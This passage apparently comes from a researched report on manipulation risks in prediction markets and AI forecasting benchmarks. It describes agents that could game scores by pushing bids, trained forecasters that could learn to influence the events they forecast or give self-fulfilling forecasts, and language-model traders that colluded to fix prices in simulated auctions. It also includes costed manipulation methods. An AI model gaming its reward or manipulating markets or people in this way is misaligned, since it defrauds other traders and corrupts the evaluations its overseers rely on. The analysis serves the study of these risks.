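The error in the price is therefore the whale's share of the money multiplied by the whale's own error. In the simulations, a whale who overvalued the contract by ten points needed about 40% of all the money, or about 67 times as much as the average trader had, to distort the price meaningfully. By the formula, that share would move the price by four points.

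The 40% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes the whale's error is mild. A whale that valued the contract 40 points too high would need only 10% of the money to have the same effect. Smart and colleagues also gave the other traders fresh, unbiased information at every step, which gave the simulated market a built-in way to recover. Moderate herding hardly slowed the recovery in their simulations, but when traders relied entirely on the price, the recovery was slower and the price oscillated.

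There is little evidence on the largest markets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a five-point price move might last longer there, because it would cost more to reverse and other traders would be more likely to think it came from someone with information. Nobody has tested this with random trades because of the cost.

### A score that rises with the bid

A benchmark that values open positions at the current bid rewards an agent for raising the bid. Suppose an agent holds 3,000 contracts and the bid is 48 cents, so the position counts as $1,440. If the bid rises to 55 cents, the agent's score rises by $210, even though the event is no more likely.

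Raising the bid can be very cheap. If the ask is 56 cents, an agent that can post its own orders only has to offer 55 cents for a single contract. If cheaper contracts are on offer, it has to buy those first. For example, 400 contracts at an average of 53 cents cost $212, plus about $7 in Kalshi's general fee, and the benchmark values them at $220 once the bid is 55 cents. If the contracts are worth 50 cents, the agent has given up about $19 in expected value and added $211 to its score.

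If the benchmark takes its final reading at a known time, a trader only has to keep the price moved until then. Even the trades in Iowa kept half their effect for up to two hours, so recovery within a day protects a leaderboard less than it protects newspaper readers.

Prediction Arena used this method of valuation, but its agents could only accept existing offers. Buying those offers raises the ask, but the bid rises only if other traders raise it, so the agents had less opportunity to inflate their own account values. Still, $210 is 2.1% of a $10,000 account, and the models in second and third place on Kalshi finished only half a percentage point apart.

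Counting only final payouts removes this reward if the agent must hold every contract until it resolves and scoring waits until all of them have resolved. Each contract then pays $1 or nothing regardless of its earlier price, so overpaying is a loss. If the agent can sell earlier, it may still profit by pushing the price up and selling to people who follow, though this is difficult when nobody follows. Rhode and Strumpf calculated that the October attacker on TradeSports would have lost over 10% by buying the contracts back immediately, while the September attacker would have gained 4% at most. Counting only final payouts also doesn't help if the agent uses the price to profit in another market, or if the price changes what people do about the event.

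Benchmarks without trading can have a similar weakness when they score agents against the market price. Foresight Arena's Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. Suppose an event is 60% likely and both the agent's forecast and the market price are 60%, so the agent's expected Alpha Score is zero. If the agent's owner pushes the market to 70% just before the deadline, the expected score rises to 0.01, about twice the lead that Claude Opus 4.5 had after 50 rounds. Waiting for the outcome doesn't fix this, because the benchmark has already recorded the distorted price. Moving the price is expensive but still possible in the heavily traded markets that Foresight Arena favors.

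While a question is still open, ForecastBench grades forecasts by their distance from the crowd's. An entrant could therefore improve its score by moving the crowd's price towards its own forecast. That advantage disappears when the question resolves and the benchmark grades the forecast against the real outcome instead.

### How much a small account can move

Zhang and colleagues claim that their agents were too small to move prices, and the Kalshi inflation contract described earlier partly supports this. Prediction Arena's cap allowed about $1,500 in one market. That would have bought all 105 contracts on offer at 32 cents and less than half of those at 33 cents, raising the ask by one cent.

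The bid was easier to move. It stood at 28 cents, four below the ask, so a trader could have raised it by three cents by bidding 31 cents for one contract. That would have added $90 to the score of an agent holding 3,000 contracts valued at the bid. A wide spread lets a trader change the quoted price without buying up the existing sell orders.

Other markets are much thinner. In the SpaceX launch market, FutureSearch could have bought less than 2% of what it wanted. In Prediction Arena, Kalshi rejected orders for lack of a seller, which also suggests limited liquidity. On Manifold's dollar markets, where the average market had $176 of trading, less than $16 was enough to move the price by four points.

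The claim is reasonable for a busy contract on a national election, where a $10,000 account would have little effect. It is much less reasonable for the quiet markets on epidemics or bank failures. A benchmark would have to compare each agent's orders with the order book at the time.

### Many agents built on one model

Prices can also be wrong when nobody is trying to move them. The case for trusting a crowd depends on its members making different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but agents that run on the same language model may make the same mistakes.

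Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often pairs of AI agents were wrong on the same questions in a simulated market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, each started with $100 and traded on 50 two-answer questions from a quiz about common misconceptions. The correlation between the agents' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones.

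If N agents have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more barely helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. The market of ten chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The safest reading is that ten agents were no better than one, and forty did no better either.

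Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model favor the kinds of answers evaluators prefer. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to about 0.40. Telling the agents to play different roles, such as a skeptic or a specialist, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

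These figures shouldn't be applied directly to current forecasting agents, because the models were small, they couldn't search for news, and the quiz questions were designed to mislead. Some questions are also hard for everyone, so even unrelated forecasters would share some errors. But larger models from different companies also tend to make errors on the same questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama on deciding how markets should resolve and found error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time.

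*Machine Spirits* (2026) simulated asset markets in which every trader used the same model. When a bubble formed, the agents converged on the same mistaken strategy, although their individual predictions still varied. Human participants in earlier experiments had behaved similarly, so the problem isn't unique to AI. But AI makes it newly possible for thousands of separate accounts to run on one model.

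Under Smart and colleagues' formula, if agents built on one model hold 30% of the money in a market and all overestimate an event's probability by ten points, the price will be about three points too high. This can happen without any large account or any attempt to move the price. Other traders can profit by correcting the error, as they can after a deliberate push, but agents that rely on the market price won't correct it. Good Judgment found that GPT-4.5's forecasts almost exactly tracked the prices it saw, which suggests that some agents would leave a distorted price uncorrected.

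Automated traders can also overreact together. Daily Racing Form reported that someone at Emerald Downs, a racetrack near Seattle, bet $100,000 on a horse called Lonely and Free and later cancelled the bet. Before that, only about $14,000 had been bet on which horse would win the race. Betting programs responded to the large bet, and the total reached about $84,000, at least $50,000 more than usual. With the original bet gone, Lonely and Free's odds were 52 to 1, so at most about $1,600 of that money was on her. She lost by a neck. Camerer's cancelled bets had almost no net effect because bettors reacted in different ways, a protection that is missing when programs all react in the same way.

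## Can a trader change the event or the record that settles it?

A trader can also profit from outcome manipulation, which means making the event happen or changing the record that the exchange checks to decide whether it happened. Counting only final payouts removes much of the reward for pushing up a price, but it does nothing to prevent outcome manipulation, because the manipulated contracts pay out.

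### What a change in probability is worth

If a trader holds N contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens, raising the event's probability by d increases their expected payout by N × d dollars. Under Prediction Arena's limit of about $1,500 per market, a trader could buy about 3,000 contracts at 50 cents each, and raising the probability by ten percentage points would then increase their expected payout by about $300.

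A $300 gain wouldn't pay for much bribery or foreign travel, but it is far more than the cost of sending an email or spreading a false rumor. The possible gain is larger on cheap contracts, because the same money buys more of them. At 5 cents each, $1,500 buys 30,000 contracts, and a ten-cent rise in their price earns $3,000.

Fortune (2024) reported that one trader made about $40 million from two Polymarket contracts on the 2024 US presidential election. A share can't earn more than $1, so the trader must have held at least 40 million shares. A rise of one percentage point in both prices would have added at least $400,000 to their value.

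A trader gains less from securing one vote as more people share the decision. Suppose a majority vote settles the event and each voter is equally likely to choose either side. Securing one vote raises the probability of the trader's preferred outcome by half the chance that the other voters split evenly.

| Number of voters | Rise in probability from securing one vote | Worth to a holder of 3,000 contracts |
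|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | $1,500 |
| 9 | 13.7 points | $410 |
| 101 | 4.0 points | $119 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.04 points | $1.20 |

Real elections are usually less sensitive than this because one candidate is ahead, so a single vote matters even less. A false story that reached many voters could affect the result more than a single vote could.

The trader also has to buy before anyone guesses the plan. If sellers expected the trader to raise the probability by ten points, they would charge ten cents more and the gain would disappear. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed this problem for markets in which employees can bet on their own company's results and then influence them.

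### The five-minute Bitcoin contract

The best evidence comes from a contract that a trader could win by buying or selling Bitcoin. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket opened a market that paid $1 on "up" if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new period began every five minutes, day and night. Polymarket took each price from a single reading by Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. In the median period the price moved by 0.066%, so moving the price slightly at the end could change the result.

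*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) begins with a model in which Bitcoin's true value is equally likely to be high or low. Some traders know which, and the others buy or sell at random. The market maker that sets Bitcoin's price can't tell the two groups apart, so it raises the price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale. A manipulator who knows nothing about Bitcoin's value buys the "up" contract. If the next Bitcoin order is a purchase, the contract is already winning, so the manipulator doesn't spend money pushing the price higher. If it is a sale, the manipulator buys Bitcoin just before the close to bring the price back up.

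Ordinary buyers of the contract are worse off even when no manipulator is present. If the market maker has no reason to suspect manipulation, an early sale followed by a late purchase returns Bitcoin to its starting price, where the contract has an even chance of paying. But if the market maker suspects that late purchases are attempts to push the price up, it raises the price by less, and Bitcoin ends slightly below where it started. In Dai and colleagues' example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time.

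Their formulas imply that the manipulator in this example buys only about 4% of the contracts and makes about 5 cents on each. About 73% of the ordinary traders' loss goes to the market maker who sells the contracts, 20% pays for the pushes, and the remaining 7% is the manipulator's profit.

A push matters only if earlier buying and selling have nearly balanced, which is less likely when more people trade before the close. If 30% of orders come from informed traders, as in the example, the chance that a push could matter is 50% after one order, 15% after ten and less than 0.1% after a hundred. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend longer contracts, or settlement on an average price.

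### What happened on Binance

To test the model, Dai and colleagues used trading records from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared July to October 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contract, with the eight weeks after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by 50% relative to the rest of the period. About a tenth of the price movement in those seconds reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the trades were not based on new information.

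Late trading was heaviest when a push could most easily change the outcome. In about 6% of periods, the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The late surge in trading was 3.9 times as large in those periods as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods, 1,613 in all, with the most one-sided late trading. In each of these, the net flow in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times the period's usual level. When that trading went against the side that Polymarket's traders favored, the underdog won far more often than usual:

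| Price of the favored side ten seconds before the close | Underdog's win rate after heavy late trading in its favor | Underdog's win rate in other periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| 60–70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% |
| 70–80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 80–90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| 90 cents or more | 34.2% | 1.0% |

These figures show that results often changed when there was heavy late trading, but not the traders' motives. Bad news about Bitcoin would also cause heavy selling and make a favored "up" contract lose. Some of the trading might have been hedging by people who had sold contracts. Dai and colleagues answer that a contract priced above 90 cents hardly responds to small moves in Bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to hedge. They add that a hedger would have bought gradually instead of waiting for the last ten seconds.

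A push could be cheap. The 1,613 periods were quiet ones, often at night or on weekends, with a typical net flow of $18,000 in ten seconds. Sixteen times that is about $290,000. A trader who bought that much Bitcoin and resold it for 0.05% less would lose $145 before fees, but could recover that on 3,000 contracts by raising their probability of winning by five percentage points.

### Who lost, and what stopped it

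Every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each account's profit. They labelled 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators because each had traded in at least five of the suspect periods and made at least $2,000 across them. These accounts gained $8.2 million in total in those periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. The market makers earned $3.1 million in the other periods.

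The 821 accounts roughly broke even outside the suspect periods, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that the accounts' advantage came from manipulation. This is weak evidence, because accounts selected for their profits in certain periods will show a profit there even if they were merely lucky, and lucky accounts would also break even elsewhere. The $8.2 million excludes Polymarket's fees and the cost of pushing Bitcoin's price. Binance's trading records don't identify traders, so the study can't show that the people who pushed the price were the people who held the contracts.

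The effect of changing the contract is more convincing evidence. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same source and the same kind of single reading, but its late surge on Binance was only about 7%, with no reversal afterwards. In August 2026, weeks after Dai and colleagues posted their first draft, Polymarket replaced the single reading with an average. From 14 August, that average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds moves it only a sixth as much as it would move a single reading.

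In the 79 days before the change, late trading was 30% above its old level and 3.3 times as heavy in close contests as in others. In the 79 days after 14 August, it was 13% above the old level and no heavier in close contests. Polymarket's rule would not have affected when news arrived, so the drop is strong evidence of manipulation. Dai and colleagues also report that the profit made in suspect periods by 921 accounts they had labelled as manipulators before the change fell from $7.4 million to $8,000, but accounts that had merely been lucky would have stopped winning too.

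There was little sign that traders had instead spread their attempts to move the price across the whole minute. Some other exchanges already avoid settling on a single price reading. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds, and the Nasdaq-100 index options that US regulators approved in April 2026 settle on prices from a closing auction, which combines many people's orders.

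### A thermometer in Paris

In the Bitcoin market, traders changed the event itself. Changing the record can be easier. Polymarket settled its bets on the highest temperature in Paris using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April, the readings had begun to fall when they rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day had more than twice the usual betting.

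One trader staked $119 on the temperature passing 18°C on 15 April and made $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Each winning contract pays $1, so the trader paid an average of about half a cent for each. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, no other weather station in the area recorded the jump in temperature, and the trader later deleted the account.

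Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with airport police. The strange readings and the winning bet are well documented, but neither report identifies anyone who touched the sensor or shows that the trader was involved. The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter came from online forums. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport.

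### A map of the war in Ukraine

In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, the result depended on whether Russia captured one road intersection. That result would stand even if Russia later lost it. The main source for settling the contract was a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank.

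Just before the contract resolved, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance on the town, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that the market had drawn $1.3 million and that some bets could return up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents per share that pays $1.

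The institute admitted that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map. It later removed a researcher's name from its website, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. Neither outlet produced evidence that the person who edited the map had placed a bet or taken money from anyone who had. The institute said that it had never agreed to let anyone settle bets with its maps.

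### A reporter under threat

Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under Polymarket's rules an intercepted missile didn't count. People who had bet on No therefore wanted the article to say that only debris had fallen.

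Fabian describes the campaign in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026). It began with polite emails asking for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged reply in which Fabian appeared to agree. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist part of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the report. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent death threats and details about Fabian's family, and said that Fabian was about to cost Haim's group $900,000. The messages cost almost nothing to send, and with $900,000 at stake, each percentage point they added to the chance that Fabian would give in was worth $9,000.

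Fabian told the Washington Post, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, that he had considered changing the report, but he kept it as it was and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The claim that bettors pressed Fabian to rewrite the story is well supported, because the journalist's acquaintance admitted betting. The $900,000 figure comes only from the man who made the threats.

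None of this required access to a sensor or a map. A language model that could send email could easily have produced the early messages, including their false claims and forged screenshot.

### A disputed vote

Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA can decide disputed results on Polymarket by vote. Anyone can dispute a result by posting a bond during a two-hour challenge period, according to Fortune. In March 2025 a $7 million market on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine resolved as Yes, although the two governments hadn't signed one.

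Cointelegraph quoted a researcher who alleged that one person had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, through three accounts and had profited from the false result. A CoinDesk report, preserved in boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, focused on an account with about 1.3 million tokens and said nobody seemed to have made much money. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the vote, 1.3 million were about 6.5%, so either holder would have needed other voters' support to win.

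UMA's supporters denied that anyone had attacked the system, according to another copy of CoinDesk's report, posted on cryptonewz (2025). Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon but refused refunds, according to a follow-up on cryptonewz (2025). The claim that someone plotted to cause the early payout remains an allegation.

Voters can decide how a contract settles even if nobody cheats. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket would launch its US exchange that year. The company had opened the exchange to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether this counted as a launch, and the question went to a vote.

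### Rewards that don't pay for harm

These cases show that people will go to surprising lengths to win a bet, but they don't show how often this happens. The incidents that became public were mostly crude, and a subtler change to a record might go unnoticed. Some of the incidents also endangered people who had placed no bets. For example, pilots and air traffic controllers rely on readings from the Charles de Gaulle station.

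*Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) proposes making a forecaster's expected reward rise as the good outcome becomes more likely, so that the forecaster doesn't gain by causing harm. Suppose a company wants to know whether a product will be ready on time. It could reverse the sign of the Brier score, so that higher is better, and add one point if the product is ready. An honest forecaster who gives the right probability q then expects a reward of −q(1 − q) + q = q², so delaying the product would lower the expected reward.

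Shi, Conitzer and Guo proved that with n forecasters, such rewards may cost the organizer roughly n times as much as an ordinary scheme. They also depend on an honest record, since a forecaster who can't finish the product could still falsify its completion date. An exchange can't use this method, because whenever one trader gains from an outcome, another would have gained from the opposite one.

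### Which contracts one person could change

The cases and the arithmetic suggest a rough order, from the most exposed contracts to the least:

| What decides the contract | Who could change the result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker's exact words | The speaker, alone | One person has full control |
| One sensor, map or news report | Anyone who can reach the device, the editor or the reporter | Suspected tampering in Paris, an unauthorized map edit, threats against Fabian |
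| An asset's price at a single moment | A trader with a few hundred thousand dollars, in quiet hours | Strong statistical evidence from Bitcoin |
| A sports match | A player or referee | Depends on a small number of people |
| An asset's average price over a minute | A trader with much more money | Little sign of it after Polymarket's change |
| A national election | Normally nobody alone | One vote in a million adds at most about 0.04 points |

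The order would change with each contract's terms. An election contract that paid out on one news outlet's announcement would belong near the top, and a temperature contract that used the median of ten stations would be much safer.

AI benchmarks have relied heavily on contracts that a few people or one instrument can settle, mainly sport in Prophet Arena and daily temperatures in Prediction Arena. An agent can't change New York's weather, but the Paris case suggests that someone with access to a thermometer could change the official reading. Prediction Arena's agents had no way to ask anyone to tamper with one. FutureSearch's contract on SpaceX launches depended largely on SpaceX's own decisions.

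Foresight Arena looks for questions with heavy trading, but heavy trading makes manipulating the outcome more profitable, because traders can buy more contracts before their buying moves the price. The $14 million market on Iranian strikes was far larger than most, yet bettors believed one reporter's wording could decide the result.

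## Would a trained forecaster learn to manipulate?

The gamblers who pressed Fabian to change a news report worked out for themselves that changing it would make them money. A language model might also try to influence events, either because training had rewarded it for doing so or because it reasoned, without any such reward, that doing so would help. Whether training can teach a model to manipulate events depends mostly on what its output can affect before it receives the reward.

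### From forecast to reward

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model usually answers the same question several times. Software scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Most of the forecasters described below were trained with a version of this method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO can reinforce manipulation only if the model tries it, the attempt affects the real world before the event is over, and that attempt then scores above the group's average.

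| Where the reward comes from | What the output can change before the reward arrives | Tools needed for influence | What training could reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events already over | Nothing about the event | None would help | Finding leaked answers |
| Open events, with forecasts kept private | The event, but only through other tools | Email, a social media account or a trading account | Actions that make the forecast come true |
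| Profit from live trading | The price with every order, and sometimes the event | A trading account is enough to move prices | Pushing a price, or making a contract pay |

A model trained on questions about past events can cheat only by finding the answers, so developers try to hide later news from it.

Private forecasts of open events can't change anything by themselves, but an agent with other tools could still gain by influencing the events it forecasts. Suppose it makes four attempts at a toss-up question. In three, it reads the news and forecasts 50%. In the fourth, it also emails an official, which makes the event 95% likely, and forecasts 95%. Software scores all four forecasts against the same outcome. The fourth attempt has a much better expected Brier score than the others, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat everything it did in that attempt, including sending the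 email.

If the agent had sent the email and still forecast 50%, all four attempts would have scored the same, and training would not have reinforced any of them. Comparing attempts on one outcome therefore only weakens the reward for influence, whereas taking away the email account eliminates it.

An agent rewarded for its profits from live trading can already affect the market through its trades. How quickly it would learn to manipulate depends on how much luck affects the reward. If the agent buys 3,000 contracts at 50 cents and sends an email that makes the event ten percentage points more likely, its expected profit rises by $300, but whether the event happens changes the profit by $3,000. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 190 positions with an email and 190 without to show that the emails helped. But if the reward values open positions at the current bid, pushing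 the bid up by 7 cents adds $210 within minutes almost every time, so the agent would learn to do that much faster.

Luck slows down honest learning too. Levy tested this on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a probability and rewarding the model according to a random draw, so a correct answer of 60 gave a "yes" 60% of the time. The results were closer to those of a model trained on the true answers in one run, and closer to those of a model rewarded only for correct formatting in another.

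### How developers train forecasters now

Most published work uses events that have already ended. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later added 100,000 software-generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, since lower Brier scores are better. On 1,265 later questions, a version that combined seven answers scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market price.

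Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one contract on every question, on whichever side the model favored, at one cent above the market price. The trades made $52, a return of over 10%, although the model's forecasts were less accurate than the market prices. This can happen because the profit on a single contract depends on choosing the right side, not on how accurate the probability is. The simulation assumed that somebody was always willing to sell.

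In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the agent gather its own evidence during training. They used a 35-billion-parameter model and 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, the model could search the web up to three times, read pages and look up financial data. Filters blocked prediction-market sites and were meant to remove anything published after the forecast date. The reward was again based on the Brier score.

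On 265 new questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, scored 0.256 (lower is better). A gap that small could easily be luck, though Afifi and colleagues present it as beating the leading models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market price, which the models couldn't see, scored 0.189. Training did cut the average calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

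Live training is newer. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives a model 500 questions at 8 pm each day about events due to resolve the next day. The model makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once per attempt. The system stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes at 8:30 the next evening, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. In five days of observation, it discarded about 36% of the questions because their outcomes weren't available by the 8:30 lookup. After eight days, three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) were more accurate and better calibrated than before.

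*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model on open questions, but its reward did not depend on the outcomes. Another language model, which was not shown the outcomes, graded the agent's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. Chai and colleagues chose this method because outcomes are slow to arrive and noisy. Among 150 attempts by leading models that they checked, those with reasoning errors had picked the right outcome about as often as those without. The trained 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.134 for the market price. Influencing an event would not have raised the model's reward, but tailoring its work to the grader could have.

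| System | When the events resolved | Agent's tools in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Before training | None; headlines supplied | Brier score |
| Afifi and colleagues | Before training | Search, web pages and data, filtered by date | Brier score |
| Han and colleagues | The day after the forecast | Web search | Brier score |
| Chai and colleagues | After the forecast | Web search, web pages and a notebook | Grade for the reasoning |
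| Levy (main experiment) | Still open | None; news summaries supplied | Closeness to the market price |

Levy's reward would be the easiest of these to influence if the model could trade, because a trader can move a price long before an event resolves.

The agents' lack of tools does more to prevent manipulation than the choice of questions does. Turtel and colleagues asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Han and colleagues tested their agents on which words Google would use in an earnings call. A single speaker can determine the answer to either question, so an agent with an email account could have written to a speaker before the Google call to try to influence the result.

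### Has anyone trained on live profit?

No published system clearly trains a language model on the profit from its own live trades. Yu and colleagues cite five studies that used reinforcement learning to improve a single model's trading, but they don't say that any of the rewards came from live accounts.

The nearest case is a system that Agha (2026) built for an undergraduate thesis at Claremont McKenna College. It ran about 500 agents at a time, which traded on Polymarket questions using probabilities from a 72-billion-parameter language model, and it renewed the population through "an evolutionary selection mechanism". Over 34 days, 3,157 agents made 113,346 simulated trades. A parallel live trial made 1,791 trades from 65 wallets over 19 days and lost 7.2% of its deposits on closed positions, though the value of open positions roughly offset the loss.

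Agha's abstract doesn't specify whether paper or live trading results decided which agents survived. Paper results are more likely, because thousands of agents traded on paper and only 65 wallets held real money. In that case, the agents couldn't have gained by influencing prices, since paper orders never reach the exchange. If live profits decided survival, selection would have favored any agent that made money by moving a price.

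Agha blames the live loss on a bug that made the system place large bets when the language model had given no probability. After a fix on 20 April, 82.5% of trades won and the system made a profit. Agha submitted the thesis that same month, so the results after the fix cover ten days at most.

Agents can also adapt to live profit without retraining. The models in Prediction Arena could use summaries of their own wins and losses in their next trades. Owners of trading programs do something similar when they shut down the ones that lose and copy the ones that win. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reported that many of the most profitable wallets on Polymarket appear to be automated, and that traders made about $40 million there in a year through arbitrage (exploiting inconsistent prices). Arbitrage isn't manipulation, but firms that profit from it have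 little reason to publish their methods, so some could be training agents on live profit without anyone outside knowing.

### The credit-assignment argument

The best reason to think careful training is safe comes from credit assignment, the way a training method determines which outputs to strengthen. If nobody reads or acts on a forecast until the event is over, and the agent has no other way to affect the event, the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. Training therefore never strengthens a forecast that would have come true only because people believed it.

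Developers could break this condition without meaning to. Suppose a company sells forecasts, records the outcomes, and later trains a new model on those records. If some customers acted on the forecasts, training will favor self-fulfilling ones, even though the reward formula is the same as in private training.

The training method can also change what a model learns from a reward. Standard GRPO takes the gap between each attempt's score and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of the scores. Turtel and colleagues found that this division encouraged overconfidence. To see why, suppose an event is 80% likely and the model makes two attempts, forecasting 80% and 100%. The honest forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.16 against 0.20. But with two attempts, dividing by the spread gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap. The 100% forecast scores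 better whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6 and training reinforces it.

In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with standard GRPO were in the ranges 0–10% and 90–100%. The figure was 7.9% when training left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. Both versions used a proper scoring rule as the reward.

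Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the same problem for influence in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if some behavior would improve a program's score but its training method doesn't lead it to learn that behavior. A different training method can reveal the incentive by leading the program to learn the behavior, even if the scoring rule stays the same. In one of their examples of an undesirable incentive, a program owns an asset and can raise its value by publicly predicting that it will rise.

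In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast of both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training didn't teach the program to exploit this, because each update was based only on the current error and the benefit came later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to give the false forecast.

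Rewarding only immediate results isn't a reliable defense either. In another test, an agent earned more immediately by defecting but more in the long run by cooperating with its future self. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the immediate reward, so they should all have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. So did Q-learning, a simple method with no selection between copies, in three of five runs. The Q-learning agent usually repeated its previous action, so it credited its current cooperation with benefits that came from cooperating a step earlier.

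Krueger and colleagues' most realistic experiment was a simulated news site, where a program predicted which articles people would click and its choices changed the readers' interests. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers more. Among equally accurate programs, those trained this way changed readers more only if they were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit their influence on readers. The researchers also tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

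These programs were tiny, and Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into every test. Their finding still applies to anyone who chooses among forecasters by live performance. A developer might train 20 versions of an agent privately, let them all trade, and keep the one that made the most money. Selecting the winner this way would reward influence even though the training did not.

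### Influence without a reward for it

Keeping influence out of the reward also doesn't teach a model to avoid influence. An agent that had no email account in training was never rewarded or penalized for sending email. If its developer later gives it an account and tells it to make as much money as possible, what it does will depend on what else it has learned.

Training a model to forecast could also teach it things that are useful for manipulation. A model trained on Polymarket's old five-minute Bitcoin contracts would score better if it learned that a burst of trading in the last ten seconds often overturned a close result, and a trader could use the same knowledge to choose which contracts to manipulate. A very capable model might also realize that people will read its forecasts, and so choose a self-fulfilling one. This is still speculation about forecasters, but there is evidence that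 models told to make money will try forbidden methods that nobody taught them.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports on simulated auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. The instructions told each model to maximize its profit. They explained how to message the other traders but not what to say, and allowed the models to stay silent. Models from every major developer used the messages to fix prices. Grok 4 suggested taking turns ("Let's rotate who gets the high bid"), and others proposed minimum prices.

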